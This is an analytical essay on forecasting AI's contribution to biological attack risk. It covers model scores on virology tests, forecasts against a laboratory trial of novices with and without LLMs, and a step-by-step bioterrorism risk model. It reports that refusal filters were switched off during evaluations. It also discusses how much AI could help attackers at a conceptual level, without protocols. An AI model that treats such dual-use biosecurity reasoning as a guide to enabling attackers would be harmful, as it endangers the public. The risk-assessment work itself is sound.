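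Expertise in biology did not help much with this question. A virologist knows how hard the problems are and perhaps how well colleagues would handle them, but the date depended mostly on how fast AI companies were improving their models. The superforecasters had no special knowledge of that either, and they usually start from past rates of change, which works badly when the rate is rising. The survey had no separate group of AI experts, who might have come closer, as domain experts did on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

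### Scores in late 2026

The table gives scores on the full test, including questions with images. The dates for the AI models are when they were released or tested.

| Test-taker | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average virologist, in own specialties | before April 2025 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
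| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |

According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio reported that Sol also scored higher than any human expert on each of the organization's four tests of biological knowledge. Comparisons with individual experts are therefore no longer informative about the newest models.

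The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from SecureBio's testing before OpenAI released the model. It was the highest SecureBio had observed, and Astra did just as well on VCT-v2, a later version of the test, with 57.7%. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer. In its own run, OpenAI got 55.8% when it counted refusals as wrong and 63.1% when it counted them as correct, so Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding refusals gives roughly 60%, so the two organizations' results differ by a couple of points even when scored the same way.

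However, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have (61.6% compared with 67.6%).

Other developers also use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places the Beam model among the highest performers on the text-only questions, but warns that this is not a result for the full test. The report counts 279 questions in the full set, while SecureBio's original had 322, so it may have used a different version.

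### What a high score says about practical help

Someone who gets a high score can choose the right explanation for a failed experiment from a list, given a clear description of what happened. Virologists take years to acquire this skill. AI Frontiers calls the score a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability and argues that giving hundreds of millions of people access to such skills raises the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected a much smaller increase, about fivefold at the median. The larger estimate assumes that a person with a good adviser is as capable as a trained virologist, but an attacker would also need materials, a place to work and enough practical skill to follow the advice.

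Performance on one written test doesn't carry over reliably even to other written tests. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with thresholds based on experts' scores. Each threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
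|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (multiple choice) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (written answers) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Errors in published protocols (written answers) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

Astra easily passed the VCT but failed the test on published protocols, even when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Astra passed the other test that required written answers, so the lack of multiple-choice options doesn't explain this failure. Whether it passed the tacit knowledge test depends entirely on how one treats the refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as able to give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, and said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

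The scores also overstate what an ordinary user can get from a model. During SecureBio's tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biological requests. The effect of such safeguards varies by model. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

People who already know some biology may benefit most from AI help. SecureBio's scientists talked at length with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had not been trained to refuse requests, and judged that it gave experts meaningful help with tasks that could serve harmful ends. They thought a human still had to make up for its limited judgment. A novice might not notice that an experiment had failed, or know which details to describe to the model. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but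 argues that beginners can learn to ask them by using tutorials, manuals and the same AI models.

Some evidence from tasks done on a computer supports this. Scale Labs reports that, in a study it ran with SecureBio and two universities, novices using LLMs did better than trained experts on several biology tests, and consistently better than novices with only internet search. Those novices didn't have to handle cells or keep samples uncontaminated. Hong and colleagues studied novices in a real laboratory and found a gap between models' test scores and how much the models helped novices. In February 2026, ten months after o3 matched the virologists, Mueller and Donoughe, writing in *SecureBio AI*, still described the link between test scores and real-world risk as an open question.

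## Forecasts of a laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a laboratory trial, described by Hong and colleagues, to test whether beginners can act on an AI model's advice.

### How the trial worked

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates from the Boston area. Half studied a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The filters that normally block hazardous biological requests were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

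The novices then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions or teacher, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

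The tasks cover much of the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Unlike a real attacker, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project.

### A small benefit at most

Five of the 76 novices with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had LLMs (5.2%). The LLM group would have had the higher rate with one more success in that group and one fewer in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the LLM group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the LLMs could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

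The results for single tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The table uses figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which also cover a warm-up task and an extra one.

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
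| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and the LLM group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant (80% compared with 63%). That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the LLMs may have affected who stayed.

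After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. LLM users also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of LLM users than of other novices reached the step.

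The LLMs therefore probably helped a little, but too few people finished for the main comparison to detect it. Given how rarely the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Both they and most of the forecasters overestimated the beginners and the AI.

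### What the three groups predicted

Parry and colleagues asked all 77 forecasters what share of each group of novices would complete the three core tasks. The table gives their median answers. The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and those of the virologists.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet plus LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% |
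| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 47 experts (virologists and biosecurity experts) | 20% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' forecasts were nearly right for novices with only the internet but three times too high for novices with LLMs. The virologists' forecasts were more than four times too high for the internet-only group and nearly eight times too high for the LLM group.

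Surprisingly, the people who knew the work best made the least accurate forecasts. They may have found it hard to remember how difficult the tasks are for someone with no training, and most of them presumably learned with a teacher nearby. Outsiders might not have done better by asking experts, since Hong and colleagues say that expert advice and their own pilot tests also made the tasks look easier than they were. However, novices were much better at growing cells than the researchers had anticipated, even though this was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor.

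Even a forecaster who knew the success rate for each task could have been wrong about how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Multiplying the internet group's rates for these tasks gives about 1.2%, less than a fifth of the actual 6.6%. The tasks were not independent, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, and a few capable people probably did well at everything.

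The superforecasters may have reasoned that most people fail at a long and difficult project, whatever help they have. Or they may habitually give low forecasts for dramatic effects of AI. That habit would have made their forecasts less accurate in the 2022 tournament, where they underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and more accurate in this trial. One trial can't show whether their low forecasts came from good judgment or from this habit.

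### How certain is the ranking?

The groups were small and their members disagreed widely, so Parry and colleagues tested whether the differences between groups could be due to chance. None of the differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the forecast about novices with LLMs and 0.179 for the forecast about novices without them. Comparing the superforecasters with all the experts gave p-values of 0.239 and 0.727, respectively.

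However, the t-tests were not well suited to the data because they compare means, which a few extreme forecasts can shift. A few very high answers are probably why the p-value was as high as 0.727 even though the superforecasters' median was 8.2% and the experts' was 20%. A rank-based test would have been less sensitive to such answers.

Parry and colleagues also checked the order of the medians with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing answers and allowing the same answer to appear more than once. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ranking robust, which seems too strong when the order differed in up to a quarter of the samples.

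The list of the most accurate individuals is better evidence that the superforecasters had an advantage. Of the 15 people who scored best on 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to group, ten or more superforecasters would appear in the top 15 only about 1.6% of the time. But Parry and colleagues chose this cut-off, the top fifth, after trying others. And because all 12 questions concern the same trial, anyone who expected novices to do badly would probably have scored well on most of them.

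Superforecasters probably predicted the success rates in this trial better than virologists did. The comparison with biosecurity experts is less clear, and the ranking might have been reversed if the novices had done unexpectedly well.

### Success rates and uplift

The success rates are less important for policy than how much AI changes them. A forecaster can misjudge how capable beginners are and still accurately predict how much an LLM helps. The next table gives the increase that each group's medians imply, as a ratio and as a difference.

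| | Ratio of success rates | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 1.3 | +10 |
| All 47 experts | 2.0 | +20 |
| All 77 forecasters | 2.3 | +15 |
| Actual result | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Estimate for the core tasks from the combined model | 1.3 | about +2 |

The virologists came closest on the ratio of success rates. Their ratio of 1.3 almost exactly matches the combined model's estimate, while the superforecasters expected LLMs to double the success rate. The superforecasters were slightly closer on the difference in percentage points.

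The virologists' ratio may reflect their mistake about novices more than any insight into AI. A forecaster who expects 30% of novices to succeed without AI can predict at most a 3.3-fold increase, because at that point everyone succeeds, while one who expects 8% can predict up to a twelvefold increase. Ten extra successes per hundred people is also an increase of only a third from a starting rate of 30%, but more than doubles a rate of 8%.

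The trial couldn't measure uplift precisely enough to show which group's forecast was closer. The combined model's interval for the core tasks runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes the ratios from both groups' forecasts. Assuming the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the data favour a true ratio of 1.3 over a true ratio of 2 by less than three to one.

As in FRI's earlier survey, the ratio of medians may differ from the increase that a typical forecaster expected. Suppose three virologists predicted that LLMs would raise the success rate from 15% to 40%, from 30% to 75%, and from 35% to 38%. Their median forecasts are 30% without LLMs and 40% with them, as in the survey, so the ratio of medians is 1.3. But they expected increases of 2.7-fold, 2.5-fold and 1.1-fold, so the median increase is 2.5-fold. The uplift that the real virologists typically expected may be higher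 or lower than their medians suggest.

For estimating epidemic risk, the percentage-point difference in success rates is the more useful measure, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra people who could do the work. By that measure, both groups expected four or five times as many extra successes as the combined model implies.

If 30% of beginners with only the internet could do this work, as the virologists forecast, lack of laboratory skill would be a weak protection against attackers, with or without AI. The trial is evidence against that, at least for people who have eight weeks and no teacher.

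### What the result did to the epidemic forecasts

Parry and colleagues contacted the forecasters again three months later with the results of the trial, and 65 of the 77 responded. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 26 lowered them and 9 raised them. A split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if moves up and down were equally likely, so something probably pushed the estimates down. The trial may not have been the only cause, because the forecasters also saw each other's predictions and had three months of other news. A second group that answered again without seeing the results would have shown how much of the change was due to the trial.

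Respondents changed their estimates of epidemic risk much less than their forecasts of what novices could do. They thought that success at the core tasks was closely related to being able to make an influenza virus, and they sharply lowered their forecasts of how many novices could manage that. They seem to have thought that epidemic risk depends mostly on other things. This is reasonable because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices or chatbots.

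The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately also disagreed about the risk. Their median estimate was 0.18% in the first survey and 0.10% in the second. Their estimates were a little lower than everyone else's, but in the first survey the middle half ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold difference.

The respondents also imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the LLM group succeeded, the median forecast for an epidemic was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded and the internet group stayed at 5%, a fivefold uplift, it was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. These medians lie close to a straight line:

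yearly risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02% × s

where s is the percentage of novices who succeed with LLMs. On this reading, about 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with novices, and every five extra successes per hundred add another 0.1. No single forecaster need have thought this way, since the line runs through group medians. But it explains why a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the estimate. Most of the original risk came from accidents, states and trained people, which a better-informed novice doesn't change.

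These answers are hard to reconcile with some of the others. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed and put the epidemic risk at 0.3%. When forecasters were asked to suppose a success rate of 25% in the imagined trial, the median risk was 0.7%. One explanation is that a rise from 5% to 25% in a single year would also mean that AI was improving quickly, which would be worrying for other reasons. Another is that many people hadn't connected the two questions until they were asked to.

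Even the forecast of 1.3% if half of the novices succeed in the trial is lower than the 1.5% that experts in FRI's earlier survey gave if AI matched the top virology team. The two forecasts came from different people and used different definitions of an epidemic, but the lower figure is consistent with the evidential reading of the earlier survey.

The second survey also produced much narrower ranges of estimates, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. Shared evidence should bring estimates closer together, but seeing other people's answers can do the same without making anyone more accurate.

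### Will newer models help more?

After learning the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 people in the group, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so a single trial's result could be expected to differ from the forecasts by more than the forecasts typically differed from each other.

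Whether such a low forecast is sensible depends on why the LLMs helped so little in 2025. Newer models may not change much if the obstacle was manual skill, but they could help far more if the 2025 models gave bad advice.

There is evidence for both explanations. LLM users found the models less helpful as the weeks went by, while people without LLMs increasingly believed that the models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching. However, Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, the only one on which the LLM group had a lower success rate.

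Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at this task more closely in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to make a plan, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having passed the first part of this step. Only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as if most people had failed in the laboratory work.

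But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The people with good plans were probably more capable than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, the models' mistakes seem to have held the group back considerably. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they give better answers to badly written questions.

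The reason for a low success rate matters for judging the forecasters as well as the models. Someone who predicted a low rate because beginners are clumsy would have scored well even if the main problem was bad advice, and would then be too confident that the next trial will turn out the same way.

Other biologists doubt that clumsiness is much of an obstacle. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point out that US universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year, and that high-school students learn laboratory techniques.

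The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But learning to grow cells was not enough to complete the three core tasks. Students in a biology course have teachers and classmates to correct them, and more than nine out of ten people who worked without such help failed to complete all three.

AI companies have become more cautious. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about this judgment and uses it to decide on safeguards, so it is not a measurement like the trial's result. But if it is right, a success rate of 7% for novices with 2026 models looks too low. Active Site has said it will repeat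 the trial as the technology develops.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices seem to gain far more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio and others. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems with or without LLMs. The models, which included o3, were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

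With LLMs, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so they got about three and a half times as many answers right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the headline result that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The roughly 3.5-fold increase in accuracy is still much larger than the 1.4-fold increase that the combined model estimates for a typical laboratory task. A forecaster who had applied the larger increase to the laboratory would have expected a success rate of about 23% with LLMs, close to the 27% that the median forecaster predicted.

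On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices sometimes ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. In a laboratory, novices also have to describe to the LLM what is happening at the bench, so they may miss more of its good advice.

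LLMs didn't help on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper. If so, LLMs help beginners partly by finding the right source, which helps less when they already have it. That could also help explain the laboratory result, since the internet group could find good videos of many basic techniques.

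The size of the gain is uncertain because few people took part. Ten people without a science background answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming experience, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a substantial gain.

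The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for written plans. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which a few novices with LLMs also succeeded. The important measures are how many novices succeed with an LLM and how many of them would have succeeded without one.

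### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics of the trial think it tested the wrong people. They expect AI to become dangerous in the hands of trained biologists, who can make better use of it, well before it helps beginners. If governments and companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may act too late. Past attackers also had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees in science, and a biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

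The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people. Among 300 million Americans there would be 300 such people, but among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology there would be only 0.2 on average. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. If 5% of novices could succeed, an expert could be at most 20 times as likely to succeed, so novices would be much more dangerous as a group.

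But the 5% comes from people who had a free, fully equipped laboratory and had to do only part of the work. The chance that a beginner could obtain what is needed and complete a real project without getting caught must be much lower, perhaps low enough to cancel out the difference in numbers. The calculation also leaves out people between the two extremes, such as those with a bachelor's degree in biology who are good at using AI. There are more of them than people with doctorates, and they need less help than beginners.

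Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, accepts some of these limits in a post for METR. He stresses that the trial addressed only one kind of threat, and wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts. Such trials would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Experts also differ so much in experience that two randomly chosen groups might not be comparable unless they were large. To avoid this problem, researchers could have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare that expert's two results.

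The trial may also have underestimated what the models could do for novices. Participants had limited time to learn how to use them, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of struggling cells might have got them better advice. But heavy users were no more successful at growing cells than light users, so more use alone might not have helped. Righetti adds that people often need months after a model's release to build tools that make it more useful.

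New models also come out faster than anyone can test them this way. Four were released during the trial, which had taken a team of four people more than a year to prepare. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still give a reasonable idea of what people can do with AI. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than funding.

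## A step-by-step bioterrorism risk model reviewed by both groups

A laboratory trial measures only one of the factors that determine how likely an epidemic is. In his report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Righetti estimated all of them and multiplied the estimates together. He limited the model to lone attackers, meaning one to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organization. These attackers are among the least capable today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model leaves out accidents, states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

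### The six quantities

Five quantities give the yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths:

people × could make a virus × overcome practical obstacles × try that year × release causes an epidemic

Multiplying this by a sixth quantity, the deaths per epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year. The table lists Righetti's main evidence for each quantity and the kind of specialist likely to know most about it.

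| Quantity | Main evidence | Who would know most |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money, by level of education | Degree statistics and surveys of wealth | Labour statisticians |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Earlier expert estimates, forecasts, error rates in other technical work | Virologists and people who teach laboratory skills |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | Records of terrorist plots, heists and assassination attempts | Terrorism researchers and police |
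| Share who would try in a given year | Past cases and rates of other rare violence | Terrorism researchers and intelligence agencies |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Private interviews and a review of risky virus research | Virologists and epidemiologists |
| Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics | Epidemiologists and historians of disease |

Righetti considers the evidence strong for the first and last quantities, moderate for practical obstacles and weak for the other three.

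He had to rely heavily on judgment, especially when estimating the share of people who would try. Among science graduates, he counted about two past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have, which gives a rate of roughly 0.01 per million people a year. Known plots to kill US presidents suggested a rate of about 0.1 per million. He settled on 0.03, midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. For people with PhDs he used 0.3 per million, although forecasts in the survey by Williams and colleagues implied 1 to 100. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and he treated their answers as an upper bound.

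He estimated laboratory success from how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed in that time. He assumed that about half give up each time the required effort doubles, so few would last a year. AI would therefore raise the overall success rate much only if it helped beginners succeed within three to six months.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

In Righetti's main AI scenario, one trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. Another shows that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow where the scenario changes them. The last row is the product of the estimates in each column, using his assumption that 20% of releases cause an epidemic.

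| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The last row adds up to 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.0% that Righetti obtained from simulations. People with PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk today but a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60%. The model gives some support to both sides of the argument over whom to test, because trained biologists are the larger danger now, but novices would be if AI raised their success rate by close to ten percentage points.

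The trial result alone would raise the total from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumed that AI this capable would double the success rate for people with PhDs and increase it tenfold for people without science degrees, which brings the total to 0.69%. The rest of the increase comes from his assumption, which no laboratory trial can test, that twice as many people without PhDs would try, because they would know that AI had improved their chances.

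AI's help with planning doesn't change any number in the table. People who succeed in a laboratory without AI are unusually capable, so they are probably better than average at planning too. Those who succeed only because of AI would be more ordinary. Righetti assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly offset this difference, so he left the rate at 26%. In one passage he gives 50% instead, which would put the risk in the AI scenario at about 2%.

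### Expected deaths

Righetti estimates that the scenario raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Dividing the 12,000 extra deaths by the increase in probability gives the average size of an epidemic:

12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Yet Righetti's own estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which would imply about 21,000 extra deaths a year. The figures differ because he ran the model 100,000 times, drawing new values for the quantities each time, and reported the median. In a small share of runs the epidemic is likely or enormous, and these runs raise the average far more than the median.

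Expected deaths are, strictly speaking, an average. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, Righetti's published ranges imply an average about four times the median, or about 50,000 extra deaths a year. The difference matters for policy because Righetti values each life at $8.75 million. The median of 12,000 deaths a year then equals a loss of about $100 billion, and the average would justify spending about four times as much on safeguards.

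### The review

In March and April 2025, six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. The experts included a terrorism researcher, a biostatistician, a biosecurity consultant and a scientist who builds AI systems for research, but Righetti lists no virologist. He recruited people he could reach and deliberately included some who had published different views. The superforecasters included Dan Mayland, who also forecast the Millennium Prize question. Righetti paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400 for about five hours' work.

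The reviewers first quickly guessed the number of capable people and the risk of an attack. They then read the evidence for each quantity and gave low and high estimates (the 5th and 95th percentiles) for each kind of attacker. An interactive version of the model multiplied their answers, and they could accept the result or give a different final estimate. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Righetti also alerted people whose answers had clear errors or inconsistencies.

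The table compares the final estimates. For the reviewers, the bracketed range runs from the median low estimate to the median high estimate, so it reflects a typical reviewer's uncertainty rather than disagreement among reviewers.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The 6 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly risk with AI | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
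| Expected deaths a year today | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to his own, which is fair given how wide the ranges are. But the estimates differ more on how many deaths AI adds. The medians imply 12,000 extra deaths a year for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts.

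The superforecasters seem to have expected AI to have a larger effect than the experts did. A combined median normally lies between the two groups' medians, so the superforecasters' median must have been about 2,000 deaths or fewer today and about 8,000 or more with AI, at least a fourfold increase. The experts' median rose by only 40%. With so few people, one or two different answers could have changed this result.

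The largest difference Righetti reports on any single quantity is over how many people would attempt an attack. The median superforecaster gave somewhat higher rates than he did for every kind of attacker, and for science graduates the range was about three times as high as his. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, for instance because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. For people without science degrees, the experts thought 5.5% to 40% of those who could make a virus would overcome the practical obstacles, while Righetti had estimated 10% to 70%. Both groups thought the chance of a release causing an epidemic depended on the attacker's training, whereas he had used the same figure for everyone.

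Three reviewers declined to assume that AI would lead more people to try, and one of them called the idea too speculative. Without that assumption, Righetti's central estimates give a risk of about 0.7% in the AI scenario, close to the reviewers' median of 0.6%. Much of the gap between him and the reviewers may therefore come from this assumption, though they also changed other quantities.

### What agreement among eleven readers can show

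The review makes it less likely that the model contains an obvious error. A terrorism researcher would probably have noticed if Righetti's attempt rate were absurd, and could have given a final estimate different from the model's. Some reviewers moved away from the model's result, but most stayed fairly close.

The review is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right. All eleven people had read Righetti's figures and reasons, and they used his list of quantities, his three kinds of attacker and his evidence. If he had left out an important way for an attack to succeed or fail, they would probably have left it out of their estimates too. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between giving people detailed information and anchoring them to it.

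Even moderate anchoring could hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose each reviewer ended up halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between their own view and Righetti's estimate. Someone who would have given a tenth of his figure would then appear to differ from him only about threefold, and the reviewers' median of 0.6% for the AI scenario would have been about 0.36% if they had never seen the draft. Comparing the reviewers' quick guesses with their final estimates would show how far they moved, but Righetti's discussion of the results doesn't include this comparison. Some of the movement would also reflect what they learned from the evidence, not just anchoring. Righetti could have separated the two effects by giving half the reviewers the evidence without his estimates.

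The earlier survey by Williams and colleagues is a partly independent check, since its respondents gave broadly similar medians without seeing the draft. But the survey covered a different set of epidemics, Righetti used its forecasts for several of his quantities, and all five superforecasters had taken part in it.

The review also can't establish that experts and superforecasters think alike, because with only five superforecasters, a large difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed. Even the full range of the five superforecasters' answers, from lowest to highest, has only about a 94% chance of containing the median of all similar superforecasters.

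### Splitting the question or asking it directly

The Forecasting Research Institute directly asked respondents in its larger survey for the probability of an epidemic. A direct forecast can account for routes to an epidemic that no model includes, but it doesn't show why people disagree. One person may give a low figure because they think beginners are clumsy, and another because they think hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. A laboratory trial would give only the first person much reason to change their estimate.

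Splitting the estimate into steps makes such an update easy to calculate. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimated gain from LLMs was about two percentage points in the combined model. If science graduates' success rate in Righetti's model rose by the same amount, from 1% to 3%, the yearly risk would go from 0.16% to about 0.22%. This is only an illustration, because the trial covered just part of the work. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to change. Specialists could also estimate only the quantities they know about, though someone would still have to combine them.

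The main drawback is that errors multiply. If each of the five probability quantities is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly five. If each is half its true value, the product will be 32 times too low. One reviewer worried that the process compounded errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

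Estimates for different steps are quite likely to err in the same direction, because people tend to treat each step as unrelated to the others. Righetti warned reviewers about this mistake, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants who succeeded at one core task were more likely to succeed at the others. Reviewers were supposed to estimate practical success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, but one said the two kinds of success were too intertwined to estimate this way.

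Multiplication can also give too low a result when a step can be completed in several ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which splits biological risk into the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm, points out that an attacker needs only one route to work. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 36%. A forecaster who considers only one route will underestimate that step and therefore the total.

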